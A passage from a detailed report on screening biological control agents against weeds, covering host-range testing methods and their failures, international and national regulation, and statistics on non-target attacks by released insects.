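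Glasshouse tests have also overstated how many non-target plants fungi infect outdoors. Barton (2011) counted 28 species of fungi released against weeds worldwide. Together they had infected only six non-target plant species outdoors, although many more plants had developed symptoms in glasshouse tests.

Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues (2014), in *Successes we may not have had*, point out that an agent may seldom meet a plant outdoors if the two live in different habitats or regions, so laboratory tests can overstate the risk to that plant. One way to recognise these false positives is to study a native relative of the candidate agent. *Interpreting host test results* compares the laboratory and field diets of a native North American leaf beetle, then uses the difference to reconsider the risk from a European relative, a candidate for controlling the invasive vine pale swallow-wort. This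 method works only if the two beetles behave alike.

No-choice tests can also miss attacks if they use too few plants. If researchers test *n* plants and the insect attacks none, the true attack rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), with 95% confidence. This upper limit is 26% for ten plants, 9.5% for 30 and 1% for 300. New Zealand programmes use roughly 30 replicates per species.

### Can females mature eggs on the plant?

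In many insects, newly emerged females must feed before they can produce eggs. Researchers can keep young females on a test plant for several weeks, then dissect them or move them to the target plant to see whether they lay eggs. If the females never mature eggs, the test plant alone cannot sustain a population, even if adults chew its leaves. The test helps distinguish sustained attack from spillover.

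The test can understate risk when adults and larvae eat different things. Female broom seed beetles, for example, feed on pollen before they lay eggs on green pods. Females that cannot mature by feeding on a plant might still lay eggs on it after feeding on something else, so a negative result does not rule out spillover onto that plant.

Some researchers also keep the agent on a non-target plant for several generations. Landcare Research's *New insights into predicting non-target impacts* recommends this as a way to refine predictions. In one such experiment, a moth proposed against Brazilian peppertree in Florida performed better on a native sumac after several generations with nothing else to eat. Researchers counted this against the moth and dropped it. But the moth probably would not have faced the same pressure to adapt outdoors, where peppertree is abundant.

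### Choice tests and the broom seed beetle

Researchers developed choice tests, which put the target in the cage too, to avoid the false positives of no-choice tests. An insect that can reach its preferred host will often ignore plants it would otherwise accept. But choice tests can miss plants that the insect would attack in the field when its preferred host is absent. The broom seed beetle, *Bruchidius villosus*, is the standard example.

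The beetle's larvae eat the seeds of Scotch broom, a European shrub that has invaded New Zealand. In 1985 researchers in Britain ran no-choice tests on 13 other plant species and a choice test in a field cage with seven. The beetles laid eggs only on broom and another species in the same genus. The tests left out tagasaste, a fodder shrub from the Canary Islands that is common in New Zealand, because it doesn't produce pods in the British climate.

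Researchers in New Zealand tested the beetle on tagasaste, but only in choice tests, which Haines, Syrett and colleagues describe in *Ruling out a host-range expansion*. Each plastic box held five male and five female beetles for six days, with cut twigs of broom and one other plant, both bearing young pods. The researchers used one or two boxes per plant species. In the tagasaste test, females laid an average of 18.4 eggs each on broom and none on tagasaste. New Zealand released the beetle in 1986, and choice tests in Australia in 1994 supported the earlier finding.

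In 1999 researchers found the beetle emerging from tagasaste seeds in New Zealand. To test whether it had evolved to accept a new host, Haines and colleagues repeated the 1985 procedure with beetles from New Zealand in 2001, and in 2002 with beetles from the British site that had supplied the original beetles. The New Zealand females laid 25.5 eggs each on broom and 1.0 on tagasaste. The British females laid 12.3 on broom and 0.7 on tagasaste, although they had never encountered tagasaste pods before they were shipped. So the beetle had probably accepted tagasaste all along, and the 1985 test had missed this.

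Haines and colleagues suggest that the 1985 testing may have missed the attack on tagasaste because it used few beetles, or because of subtle differences in how researchers kept them beforehand. The first explanation is quite plausible, because in 2002 the beetles laid eggs on tagasaste in only four of ten boxes. If the 1985 beetles behaved the same way, a test with one box would have missed the attack 60% of the time, and one with two boxes 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6).

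A bigger choice test would have detected the egg-laying on tagasaste but might still have led people to underestimate the damage. Females laid 18 to 26 times as many eggs on broom as on tagasaste, which suggests minor damage in the field, yet Haines and colleagues describe the actual attack on tagasaste seeds as substantial. Paynter's explanation is that tagasaste starts flowering before broom, so beetles that come out of hibernation early are effectively in a no-choice test. When researchers later ran no-choice tests, the beetles accepted tagasaste. The gorse pod moth behaved similarly. Portuguese females strongly preferred gorse to bird's-foot trefoil when they had both, but laid about as many eggs on either when they had only one. *R. conicus* was in much the same position in the Nebraska Sandhills, where its preferred thistle was absent all year.

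The harm from the seed beetle seems modest. Tagasaste is an introduced plant and a weed in some places, though farmers, beekeepers and a threatened native pigeon all use it. Haines and colleagues note that all the tests predicted no risk to New Zealand's native legumes. Even so, the discovery led research agencies in Australia to give up their permit to release the beetle.

### Open-field tests

Paynter notes that researchers consider open-field tests the most reliable kind. They grow the test plants outdoors in the agent's native range, where insects can find plants by sight and smell, reject them and fly away. In the two-phase version, researchers first grow the target and the test plants together, then remove the target to imitate what would happen if the agent succeeded.

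One such trial tested four candidate insects for controlling blue heliotrope, a weed in the borage family. All four settled on the plot while the heliotrope was there. After the researchers removed it, two species left quickly, and a third stayed on a non-target plant for several days, feeding a little, before it disappeared. The fourth quickly colonised a non-target plant. A choice test with the heliotrope present throughout might not have shown that difference.

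These experiments are expensive and often impractical. Some countries refuse permission to grow foreign test plants, and several New Zealand plants grow poorly in Britain. New Zealand got around one such problem by using large field cages in Hawaii to test whether a gorse moth would attack tagasaste. A plant that is out of season can also seem safer from attack than it is. In one open-field experiment, the broom seed beetle did not attack an important non-target species, but it attacked the same species about as heavily as broom in a cage test where the two plants flowered at the same time.

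Briese thought it impractical to replace quarantine testing altogether. He proposed testing a few key plants both in the laboratory and in the open, and using the difference between the results to interpret the laboratory results for all the other plants.

### Scoring relative performance

Louda and colleagues concluded from their ten cases that host tests define what an agent is physiologically able to use, but not what it will use in the field. Paynter tried to narrow that gap with numbers that laboratories already collect. He and his colleagues published the full analysis in 2015. Landcare Research's *A prototype tool for calculating relative performance risk scores* gives the formula:

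combined score = (survival on test plant ÷ survival on target) × (eggs on test plant ÷ eggs on target)

The score multiplies two figures from no-choice tests, larval survival and egg-laying on the test plant, each relative to the weed. If larvae survive half as well on the test plant as on the weed, and females lay a tenth as many eggs on it, the score is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

Paynter's team calculated scores for 23 agents already released in New Zealand. They included only plants that grew there and had supported an agent's development in the laboratory, which gave 38 agent-plant pairs. They used the literature and field surveys to find which of these plants the agents attacked outdoors. "Full use" in the table means sustained attack.

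| Laboratory measure | Lowest score with any attack in the field | Lowest score with full use |
|---|---|---|
| Larval survival, no-choice | about 0.34 | about 0.44 |
| Eggs laid, no-choice | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Eggs laid, choice | 0.06 | no significant relationship |
| Survival × eggs, no-choice | 0.33 | 0.57 |

The agents attacked no plant with a combined score below 0.33, and attack became likely above that score. Choice tests were the worst at predicting attack, because of the broom seed beetle and the gorse pod moth. When Paynter left out the seed-feeders, the lowest choice-test score among attacked plants rose from 0.06 to 0.57.

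The 0.33 threshold is best treated as provisional. Paynter's team found it by looking for the lowest score with attack, which any set of results would have, so a fair test would use agents outside that set. The sample is also small. Even if all 38 plants had scored below the threshold and escaped attack, the true attack rate below it could still be nearly 8%, by the same formula as for a no-choice test. Every agent in the sample had also passed an earlier screen, and the sample included no cases of serious attack on native plants or crops. Paynter calls some of the data questionable and says that more and better data are needed.

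One threshold may not suit every agent, either. The score is the number of adult offspring per female (eggs multiplied by survival) on the test plant divided by the number on the weed. Suppose an agent's population multiplies by λ each generation on the weed outdoors, before crowding slows its growth. On the test plant, it would multiply by about λ × score if weather and predators reduced its numbers by the same proportion. To persist on a plant with a score of 0.33, the agent would have to at least triple each generation on the weed. A fast-breeding agent might therefore persist on a plant where a slow-breeding one would not.

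The threshold makes small tests more useful. If 80% of larvae survive on the weed, a survival score of 0.34 corresponds to 27% survival on the test plant. At that rate, a test with ten larvae would have no survivors only about 4% of the time.

Steel and colleagues surveyed ten agents between 2020 and 2022 to check the New Zealand results in Australia. They looked at 29 pairings of an agent with a plant that had supported it in the laboratory, and in 24 they did not find the agent using the plant. But they checked many of the plants at only one or two sites, and two of the plants grew more than 20 km from the nearest known agents. They also netted one broom seed beetle on tagasaste. The surveys alone don't test the threshold, because Steel and colleagues left the comparison with the laboratory results for a later analysis.

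### An invented candidate

Suppose researchers want to release a leaf beetle against an invasive shrub. They place 100 larvae on each test plant and count the adults that emerge. They also cage females with each plant and count the eggs. On the shrub, 80 larvae reach adulthood and females lay an average of 50 eggs.

| Test plant | Adults from 100 larvae | Eggs per female | Survival score | Egg score | Combined score |
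|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common native shrub, same genus | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Rare native shrub, same genus | 56 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | **0.42** |
| Garden shrub, related genus | 24 | 45 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Native herb, same family | 8 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Crop, same family | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Native tree, related family | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The beetle can develop on four of the six plants, so a regulator who considered only its fundamental host range would reject it. The combined scores leave fewer plants of concern. The common native shrub would look risky on survival alone, but females lay few eggs on it. The herb, the crop and the tree are of little concern.

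The result for the garden shrub is less certain than its score of 0.27 suggests. If 30 larvae had survived on it instead of 24, its score would have been 0.34. A difference of six larvae in 100 could easily be due to chance, so the researchers should repeat that test with more larvae.

The rare native shrub is above the threshold. The researchers run a choice test, and the beetles lay all their eggs on the weed. But the native shrub comes into leaf two weeks before the weed, so this is only weak evidence that the shrub is safe. The researchers therefore grow both plants outdoors in the beetle's native range. While the weed is there, the beetles ignore the native shrub. After the researchers cut the weed down, females move to the native shrub and lay eggs, and the larvae grow to adulthood, so the researchers drop the candidate. If the beetles had left the plot instead, the researchers would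 have had a reasonable case for releasing them and then surveying both native shrubs and the garden shrub.

### Smell, and plants that nobody can grow

Caged insects don't have to search for a host, a step that may rule out many potential hosts in the field. Researchers can study this step with an olfactometer, often a Y-shaped tube in which the insect walks towards one of two streams of scented air. But like any choice test, a test of which smell an insect prefers may not reveal which plants a female will accept when her favourite isn't in season. Chemistry might also improve the choice of test plants, because closely related plants can differ in the compounds that attract or repel an insect. Rapo, Eigenbrode and colleagues (2010), in *Metabolic profiling*, raised the possibility of using plants' chemical profiles alongside their family tree to predict host range.

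Rare plants are harder to test. The native species of most concern are often close relatives of the weed that are too scarce to collect or that nobody has learned to cultivate. Sometimes researchers can grow a plant in quarantine but not where they need to test it. New Zealand wanted a leaf beetle from Georgia to control tutsan, an invasive shrub with native relatives in New Zealand. The beetle was able to develop on those relatives in the laboratory, and researchers could not run a field test because they could not import the plants into Georgia and grow them there. The regulator approved the release anyway, because the plants' combined scores were well below the threshold. Researchers plan to monitor the beetle closely, which should be one of the fairer tests of the score.

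When researchers cannot test a plant, they may test a more common relative instead or estimate the result statistically. Berner (2010), in *BLUP, a new paradigm in host-range determination*, describes a statistical method for fungi and other plant diseases. BLUP stands for "best linear unbiased predictor", a technique that livestock breeders use to estimate an animal's genetic merit from the records of its relatives. Berner's version combines the disease results for tested plants with the genetic distances between species to estimate the results for untested plants.

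Such estimates assume that related plants are equally vulnerable to an agent. Related plants are often alike in whether the agent can develop on them, but less often in whether it will find them at the right time. For example, *R. conicus* attacked Platte thistle far more heavily than wavyleaf thistle, a plant in the same genus.

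## What do the FAO code and national laws require?

Host-range tests show which plants an agent can use, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. National law determines who decides and what they have to consider. A government can also use an international standard, ISPM 3, as a model for its own law or as a substitute if it has none. The standard is part of a series on plant health under the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), a treaty with over 180 parties and a secretariat at the FAO. Governments adopted ISPM 3 in 1995, revised it in 2005 and began work on another revision in 2026. Most of its provisions use the word "should" or something weaker, and it has no penalties.

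### The 1995 code of conduct

The first version was the IPPC's *Code of Conduct for the Import and Release of Exotic Biological Control Agents* (1996), which the FAO's member governments endorsed in November 1995. It was meant mainly for countries with no law, or an inadequate law, on importing agents. It divides the work among the authorities, the importer and the exporter.

Each government should name an authority, normally its national plant protection organisation, and nobody should import an agent without that authority's consent. The authority evaluates the importer's evidence and sets conditions to match the risk. It records what people release, where and in what numbers, and makes sure identified specimens go into a collection. Taxonomists can use these specimens to settle an agent's identity later. The air potato beetle's identity was still unsettled when researchers petitioned for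 its release.

Exporters should follow the importing country's rules and pack the shipment so that officials can inspect it without letting anything escape. Where possible, they should ship the organisms without their hosts, or in a dormant stage. If the importing country has little or no law on the subject, the exporting country's authority should apply the code as far as it can.

The importer does most of the paperwork, preparing a dossier before the first import. One part covers the pest, including its identity, importance and known natural enemies. Another covers the agent, including "an analysis of the host specificity" and any hazard to non-target hosts. A further part covers risks to human and animal health. An importer who wants to release the agent, rather than only study it in quarantine, also has to analyse the risks to non-target organisms and the wider environment. The dossier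 should then include a report of laboratory tests or field observations that indicate the agent's known or probable host range, and the authority should approve the testing.

The importer should also describe the emergency procedures available if the agent shows "unexpected adverse properties" after release. For a packaged product that growers have to keep reapplying, this could mean stopping sales. The procedure for a beetle that has spread over several states is much less clear.

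The code sets no minimum number of test plants and no limit on acceptable damage, so it probably wouldn't have stopped the thistle weevil *R. conicus*. The biologists of the 1960s could have completed the dossier, and an authority that cared mainly about pasture could have accepted their argument that the weevil would do little harm to native thistles. But other people might have seen that argument in time to object. The code encourages importers to consider publishing the results of each first release, and to share safety information without claiming commercial confidentiality.

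Under the code, an authority may exempt further imports of an agent from some or all requirements after the first import. But the code also notes that strains of one species can differ notably in what they attack, and it says repeat imports should be of at least an equivalent standard. Differences between strains later became a problem with the gorse pod moth in New Zealand, where an exemption based on species name alone would not have distinguished English moths from Portuguese ones.

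#### Neighbours and monitoring

Agents cross borders, so the authority should consult its counterparts in neighbouring countries "within the same ecoarea", meaning an area with similar animals, plants and climate. The consultation is meant to resolve conflicts of interest between countries, but neighbours have no veto. It also covers only countries in the same ecoarea, although some agents travel much further, often with human help.

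The code is weakest on what happens after release. Authorities should "ensure" full documentation of the release, including numbers, places and dates, but they should only "encourage" monitoring of the agent's effects on target and non-target organisms. An authority could therefore comply fully without knowing what the agent ate. If someone identifies a problem, the authority should consider corrective action and tell the people affected.

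### The 2005 revision and the agent as a possible pest

The 2005 revision, available as the IPPC's *Guidelines for the export, shipment, import and release of biological control agents* (2017), gives a much larger role to pest risk analysis, a procedure plant-health officials had developed for unwanted arrivals. They estimate how likely an organism is to enter, establish and spread, and how much damage it would do, and then choose measures to reduce the risk. The 1995 code had mentioned these methods as a way to assess a dossier. Under the revision, the authority should carry out a pest risk analysis before an agent is imported or released.

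Most of the revised standard rests on the premise that an agent "may be a potential pest itself", partly for legal reasons. The IPPC recognises each government's right to keep out pests of plants, so treating agents as possible pests brings them within the treaty. This works well for weed agents, which are chosen because they eat plants, but less well for insects that eat other insects. The standard covers indirect harm to plants, such as the loss of their pollinators, but the treaty gives governments much less basis for restricting an agent that threatens only a native moth. The revision therefore adds that governments should consider broader environmental effects, and several times gives non-target invertebrates as an example. Officials may have to refer risks outside plant health to another authority.

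Pest risk analysis is also awkward to apply to a deliberate release. A high chance of establishment and spread raises the risk from an accidental arrival, but it is what a biological control programme wants from an agent. An analyst who scored the air potato beetle on establishment and spread alone would have to rate a successful agent as a worse risk than one that died out. The section on consequences is more useful, but the analyst still needs host-range tests to complete it.

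The revision weakened several duties, which is a little surprising because concern about non-target species was high when it was published.

| Subject | 1995 code | 2005 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | The authority critically assesses the dossier | The authority carries out a pest risk analysis before import or release |
| Host range | The importer analyses it and reports tests or field observations | The importer supplies "available information", in particular a list of confirmed hosts |
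| Emergency procedures | The importer should describe them | Importers receive encouragement to describe them, and the authority is responsible for contingency plans |
| Neighbouring countries | The authority should consult them and resolve conflicts | Authorities receive encouragement to tell them about releases that may affect them |
| Monitoring | The authority should encourage it | The authority "may" do it |

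The change on host range may matter less than it seems, because an authority can require any other information it needs for its risk analysis. The word "may" in the monitoring provision could also mean that authorities have the power to monitor releases themselves. Under the standard's outline, authorities should still encourage monitoring, but neither text requires anyone to look for harm.

### The revision that began in 2026

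The European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO), a regional body that writes plant-health standards, proposed the new revision. According to IPPC (2026), the standards committee gave the proposal its highest priority in November 2025. The treaty's governing commission added it to the work programme in March 2026.

The IPPC's draft specification, *Revision of ISPM 3* (2026), calls the current standard "out of date" and difficult for countries to apply. Countries have also applied it inconsistently. Many require a certificate from the exporting country's veterinary officer for shipments of live insects, even though the world animal-health body has said that its insect standards cover only bees and insects that carry animal disease.

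A group of five to seven experts would write the new standard. They would decide whether the standard method of pest risk analysis and the concept of a quarantine pest are relevant to agents at all, as the 2005 revision assumed. They would also consider whether an intentional import needs a supplementary assessment, identify the main factors in an environmental risk assessment, and list what importers have to document. The list would cover an agent's potential to establish and spread, its host specificity, its direct and indirect effects, its benefits, and the uncertainties. The 2005 text does not list benefits and uncertainties for importers to document. The draft does not name post-release monitoring among the experts' tasks, but they could include it when they redefine the authorities' responsibilities for managing risk.

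The IPPC's *From crisis to coordination* (2026) reports that the committee approved the draft for consultation in May. Governments could comment from 1 July to 30 September, and the Canadian customs brokers' society told its members that each country could submit only one set of comments (CSCB, 2026). The committee is unlikely to decide on the comments before its next meeting in November 2026. The IPPC's *Current consultation on draft specifications for ISPMs* (2026) shows that the secretariat posted the compiled comments on three other draft specifications on 1 October 2025.

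Even a quick decision would only settle what the experts should write. The original code took a little over four years from first draft to adoption, and the first revision was adopted almost five years after its topic was proposed. At that pace, a new standard would be adopted in 2030 or early 2031.

### Who decides in each country

National laws differ mainly in which harms can block a release and whether benefits can outweigh them.

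| Place | Who decides | Main test | Public input | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | APHIS, with advice from a technical group | Risk to plants, and no likely jeopardy to listed species | Usually comments on an environmental assessment | Permits can require it |
| Australia | The agriculture and environment departments | Biosecurity risk must be very low | Comments on a draft risk analysis | No general duty |
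| New Zealand | Environmental Protection Authority | Minimum standards, then benefits against harms | Written submissions and hearings | No general duty after a full release |
| South Africa | The agriculture and environment departments | Expert assessment of the agent's risks | Mainly expert review | Permits can require it |
| Europe | Each country | Varies | Varies | Varies |

#### United States

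A weed control agent eats plants, so the Plant Protection Act of 2000 treats it as a plant pest, and releasing it requires a permit from APHIS. US law had already used the premise of the 2005 standard for decades. Researchers first send their list of test plants to the Technical Advisory Group for Biological Control Agents of Weeds (TAG), a panel of federal agencies with members from Canada and Mexico. After testing, they submit a petition for release. TAG makes a recommendation to APHIS, which decides whether to allow the release.

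APHIS also prepares an environmental assessment under the National Environmental Policy Act and usually invites comments on it. Inviting comments is largely agency practice, because the Act doesn't require a comment period for these assessments. In July 2025 the Department of Agriculture issued an interim rule that replaced APHIS's own procedures under the Act with department-wide ones.

The Endangered Species Act adds a stricter test for releases that may affect a listed species. APHIS must consult the US Fish and Wildlife Service and ensure that the release isn't likely to jeopardise the species' survival. A thistle weevil proposed today would have to pass this test because Pitcher's thistle is listed as threatened. Platte thistle, the species on which *R. conicus* did its best-documented damage, isn't listed, so only the more general environmental assessment would cover it.

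In *Science* in 2000, the ecologist Donald Strong and the entomologist Robert Pemberton criticised US law as uneven. Insects released against weeds faced a formal review because they could be plant pests, but insects released against other insects got much less scrutiny, even though they too can attack native species. The criticism was fair. The gap arose because Congress had written the plant-pest statutes to protect crops, and a parasitoid of caterpillars is no threat to a crop. APHIS revised its regulations in 2019, and they now explicitly address biological control organisms, including those that attack plant pests.

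#### Australia

Australia's Biological Control Act 1984 came out of a dispute over whether to control a weed, and it has less to do with host ranges than its name suggests. The weed, Paterson's curse (*Echium plantagineum*), is a Mediterranean plant that can poison livestock, but beekeepers value it for its nectar and some graziers in dry areas use it as fodder. When CSIRO prepared to release insects against it, beekeepers and graziers won an injunction in 1980.

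The beekeepers in that case objected because they expected the agents to work, and nobody was defending a native plant. Under the Act, governments can settle such disputes by declaring one organism a target and another an agent, after public notice and, where necessary, an inquiry. The declaration protects the release from legal challenge. An inquiry eventually found that controlling Paterson's curse would do more good than harm, and the programme resumed in the late 1980s.

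Most agents never go through this procedure. The agriculture department assesses them under the Biosecurity Act 2015, which replaced a quarantine law from 1908, and publishes a draft risk analysis for comment. The department aims to reduce biosecurity risk to a very low level, but not to zero. Separately, the environment department decides whether the species can join the list of permitted live imports. Governments consider the benefits mainly at an earlier stage, when they agree that a weed is a suitable target. In the risk analysis itself, the agriculture department therefore doesn't accept a higher risk because an agent would be very useful.

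#### New Zealand

New Zealand weighs an organism's benefits against its harms only if the organism first meets a minimum standard. Under the Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996, the regulator must refuse any organism likely to significantly displace a native species within its natural habitat or cause significant deterioration of natural habitats, whatever the benefits. Other grounds for refusal cover human health and the country's genetic diversity. The regulator must also refuse organisms likely to cause disease or act as parasites, unless that is the purpose of the release, an exception that biological control needs.

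If an agent meets the minimum standards, the regulator asks whether its positive effects outweigh the negative ones. Anyone can make a submission on a publicly notified application, and applicants and submitters can ask for a hearing. The test is whether the agent would cause significant displacement, so one that occasionally feeds on a native plant can still pass. The regulator approved the tutsan beetle even though it could develop on native plants in the laboratory.

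A full release approval applies to the organism and comes without controls. Anyone can then release it anywhere in the country, and nobody has a legal duty to check what it does. The law also allows conditional releases with controls, which could include monitoring, but these controls apply to the people who release an insect and do little to limit where it spreads or what it does.

#### South Africa

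In South Africa, agricultural law governs the import of organisms that could harm plants, and environmental law governs the release of foreign species. A national committee reviews release applications, and the process depends more on specialists than on public hearings. Beekeepers, growers and conservation groups therefore have fewer formal opportunities to object than they would in New Zealand, though the specialists may well know the agents better.

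*Plant Health Rules Become A Passport To Agricultural Markets* (2026), by the African law firm Adams & Adams, describes preparations to implement a new Plant Health Act with wider powers over inspection, quarantine, pest reporting and enforcement. These powers are more likely to affect how researchers bring an agent into quarantine than how officials decide whether to release it.

#### Europe

The European Union has no single system for approving the release of a foreign insect. It also has no harmonised legal definition of biological control, as the European Parliament (2025) noted in a resolution. Each country applies its own rules, though EPPO's advisory standards provide some common ground. A joint panel of EPPO and the International Organisation for Biological Control (IOBC) maintains these standards. In 2024 the panel revised the information that applicants should provide for a release,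 and EPPO (2025) reports that the update includes a ready-made application form. The panel has also agreed on the structure of a new standard for host-range testing, according to EPPO's report of the panel's 17th meeting.

EPPO also keeps a list of agents already in use. Its Joint EPPO/IOBC Panel can list an agent that is native or established and widespread in the region, or that at least five EPPO countries have used for at least five years. Any recorded adverse effects must be ones the panel finds acceptable. The value of five years' use in five countries as evidence depends on whether anyone was checking non-target species. *R. conicus* took about 20 years to appear on the Nebraska thistles that Louda was studying, so five years without recorded harm would not have shown that it was safe there.

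European politicians are more worried about slow approvals than about attacks on non-target species. The European Parliament voted 590 to 28 for a resolution calling for faster registration of biological control products (*Ensuring faster registration and uptake of biological control agents*). In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a legal category of "biocontrol substances" as alternatives to chemical pesticides. In *The European Commission is proposing legislation on biocontrol*, published on the campaign site Inf'OGM, Noisette (2026) objects that the definition covers microorganisms and certain natural substances but leaves out larger organisms such as ladybirds and parasitic wasps. On 12 June 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, noted that the text lacked a qualified majority. Even if it passes with that definition, national governments will still decide whether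 to release weevils and beetles.

### One weevil in two countries

*Lixus cardui* is a European weevil whose larvae bore into the stems of *Onopordum* thistles, tall spiny weeds that include Scotch thistle. Researchers judged it suitable for Australia, which released it in the 1990s, but it raised serious doubts as a candidate for the United States.

The two judgments are consistent because the plants at risk were different. Australia has almost no native plants in the thistle tribe, so the main relatives that needed protection there were crops such as artichoke and safflower. If the weevil occasionally used a wild thistle of another genus, that thistle would almost certainly be another introduced weed. North America has many native *Cirsium* thistles, and the thistle weevil *R. conicus* had already harmed some of them. A result such as "develops poorly on *Cirsium*" could therefore decide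 the outcome of an American application but would be a minor detail in an Australian one.

As with the cactus moth, approval in one country is poor evidence of safety in another, unless the two have similar native relatives of the weed. Regulators can still use laboratory data from abroad. If Australian researchers have measured survival on artichoke, nobody in the United States needs to repeat the test, provided that the insects come from the same population. But American regulators can't reuse the Australian test list, because researchers choosing plants for Australia would have no reason to include Platte thistle.

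### Did the failures cause the reforms?

The dates don't fit very well with a sequence in which biological control agents harmed native species, scientists found out, and governments then tightened the law.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1970s | Rees finds *R. conicus* eggs on native thistles in Montana |
| 1980 | A court stops the release of insects against Paterson's curse |
| 1984 | Australia passes its Biological Control Act |
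| 1991 | Experts draft the FAO code, and Howarth publishes his critique |
| 1995 | FAO members endorse the code |
| 1996 | New Zealand passes its Act on new organisms |
| 1997 | Louda and colleagues report the damage to Platte thistle in *Science* |
| 2000 | Work on revising ISPM 3 begins in May, and APHIS withdraws *R. conicus* from its preapproved list in August |
| 2005 | Governments adopt the revised ISPM 3 |

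Experts began drafting the code in 1991, so the 1997 study can't have caused it, but earlier failures may have. Biologists already knew by then that *R. conicus* used native thistles and that a predatory snail had wiped out the tree snails of Moorea, so the drafters could have had these cases in mind.

The code gives little support for that idea. Its drafters seem to have been filling a gap in regulation at least as much as responding to a disaster. The reference list contains quarantine protocols, guides to microbial safety, an FAO code on pesticides and guidelines for projects in the Pacific, but no study devoted to one agent's damage to a native species. The code's stated objectives include safety, responsible trade and help for countries without laws. It also applies the pesticide code's rules on advertising to commercial agents.

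Critics of biological control may have influenced the wording of the 2005 revision without being the reason for it. Work began in May 2000, when criticism was at its height, and the new references to non-target invertebrates match what the critics were saying. But the 1995 code had already set a review for 2001, so a revision was likely anyway. Governments had also amended the IPPC in 1997 and developed new standards on pest risk analysis, and ISPM 3 had to match them. The draft specification for the revision that began in 2026 lists outdated practice and confusion over certificates as reasons, but no case of non-target harm.

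Most national laws also had other origins. The Australian Act came from a dispute between people who wanted a weed gone and people who made money from it. The American environmental statutes of the 1970s covered highways and dams as well as insects. New Zealand's Act covered hazardous chemicals and genetically modified organisms as well as foreign species. A 1988 government discussion paper, which the FAO code cites, had already treated genetically modified organisms and foreign species together.

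The failures still seem to have changed how officials used powers they already had. American officials refused two other thistle beetles in the early 1980s and took *R. conicus* off the preapproved list in 2000 without needing a new statute, and Australian agencies voluntarily gave up their permit for the broom seed beetle. Decisions like these are harder to trace than an Act of Parliament, so a history based on statutes alone would probably understate how much people learned from the failures.

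## How often have screened weed agents attacked other plants?

By 2008, people had deliberately released 457 species of agent against weeds, and biologists have found 60 of them (13.1%) attacking other plants in the field. These figures come from the 2019 review by Hinz and colleagues, the first to try to count every known case worldwide. Because the review includes agents with no known harm, it can give a rate, which a set of case histories can't. Recent agents have a better record than early ones, and most of the unpredicted attacks were on untested plants. The review also reports false negatives in under 1% of releases, a figure that is calculated correctly but is a poor guide to how far a regulator can trust a test result.

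### How the review counted attacks

Hinz and two colleagues started from the 2014 edition of a world catalogue of weed agents, which all three had helped compile. They added cases from ten earlier reviews, from theses and unpublished reports, and from researchers they contacted. They stopped at 2008 because no later release had yet led to a recorded attack. This slightly raises the attack rate for the most recent period because it leaves out several years of releases with no known attacks.

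Sending an agent to another country, taking it from another source or using it against another weed counts as a new release. By this count, the 457 agents were released 1,517 times, and 122 of those releases (8.0%) led to an attack on another plant.

Some of the counting rules push the total up. If an agent was released against four weeds in one country and then attacked another plant, all four releases count, because usually nobody could tell which one was responsible. The total also includes three cases in which the agent responsible is uncertain. In one, fly larvae were found in a native thistle in Oregon, but nobody managed to rear them to adults and confirm the species. But the review is also bound to miss unrecorded attacks, especially by the generalist insects of the early years.

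These totals include agents that died out after release and so had little chance to attack anything. The catalogue gives a rough level of abundance for 652 of the releases, and 85 of those (13%) led to an attack, compared with 8% of all releases. Surprisingly, how common the agent became made little difference. Attacks followed 46 of the 336 releases that produced abundant agents (14%) and 39 of the 316 that produced scarcer ones (12%). Hinz and colleagues take this as a sign that host-range predictions remain accurate even when an agent becomes abundant. That may be right, though the abundance categories are crude.

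Nearly all the agents were insects. Only one of the 29 fungi attacked another plant, and none of the ten mites did, but with so few species the difference from insects could be due to chance.

### Did attacks become rarer?

The review compares the three periods of screening, from crop tests to tests on native plants. The table shows the earliest and the latest.

| Measure | Until 1960 | 1991–2008 | P value |
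|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that attacked other plants | 18.2% | 9.9% | 0.061 |
| Releases that led to an attack | 14.8% | 5.3% | < 0.001 |
| Agents that caused sustained attack | 12% | 1% | 0.021 |

A P value of 0.061 means that differences this large between the periods would occur about 6% of the time if the true rate had never changed. The fall in the share of agents is therefore not quite significant at the usual 5% level.

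The result for releases is probably weaker than it looks. The analysis treats each release as a separate observation, but many releases involve the same insect in different countries. Some regions also ran what Hinz and colleagues call "repeat" projects, which use agents with a good record elsewhere. If these projects became more common, the rate of non-target attack per release would fall even if testing had not improved.

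People have also had less time to discover attacks by recent agents. Suppose the true rate had stayed at 18.2%, and that attacks are discovered at a constant rate, with an average delay of τ years. After *t* years, people would have discovered a fraction 1 − e^(−*t*/τ) of the attacks. Agents from 1991–2008 had been out for about 19 years on average when the review appeared. For the recorded rate to drop to 9.9%, τ would have to be about 24 years.

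That seems too long to explain the whole fall. Researchers found the gorse pod moth on unexpected plants six years after its release in New Zealand, and the thistle weevil *R. conicus* was on native thistles within about a decade. But these delays come only from attacks that people have found, so they leave out the slowest ones. Shorter follow-up probably accounts for part of the fall.

It can't account for much of the fall in sustained attack, because that would require an average delay of over 200 years. Biologists have also looked harder for attacks since the late 1990s, which should have made the recent agents look worse. However, Hinz and colleagues had little information about some agents. In those cases, they assumed that attack was sustained if the agent had fed on a range of related plants in tests before release. Early agents were more likely to have such diets, so some of the 12%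 may rest on that assumption. Even so, the fall in sustained attack is the most convincing of the three trends.

#### Better tests or stricter rules?

Hinz and colleagues say that either or both could explain the improvement. They have some evidence for better testing. The share of attacks on plants that nobody had tested fell from 54% in 1961–1990 to 16% in 1991–2008, while the share of attacks that researchers had predicted, or could have predicted, rose from 33% to 70%.

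Stricter rules could produce much the same fall in attacks as more accurate tests. If officials began refusing every insect with a broad diet, attacks would become rarer even with tests no more accurate than those of 1970. A catalogue of releases can't separate the two explanations because it leaves out the candidates that officials refused.

The rise to 70% is also a concern, since somebody had reason to expect most of the recent attacks. Better tests alone would not have prevented them, because someone would also have had to refuse the release.

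### Which attacks did anyone predict?

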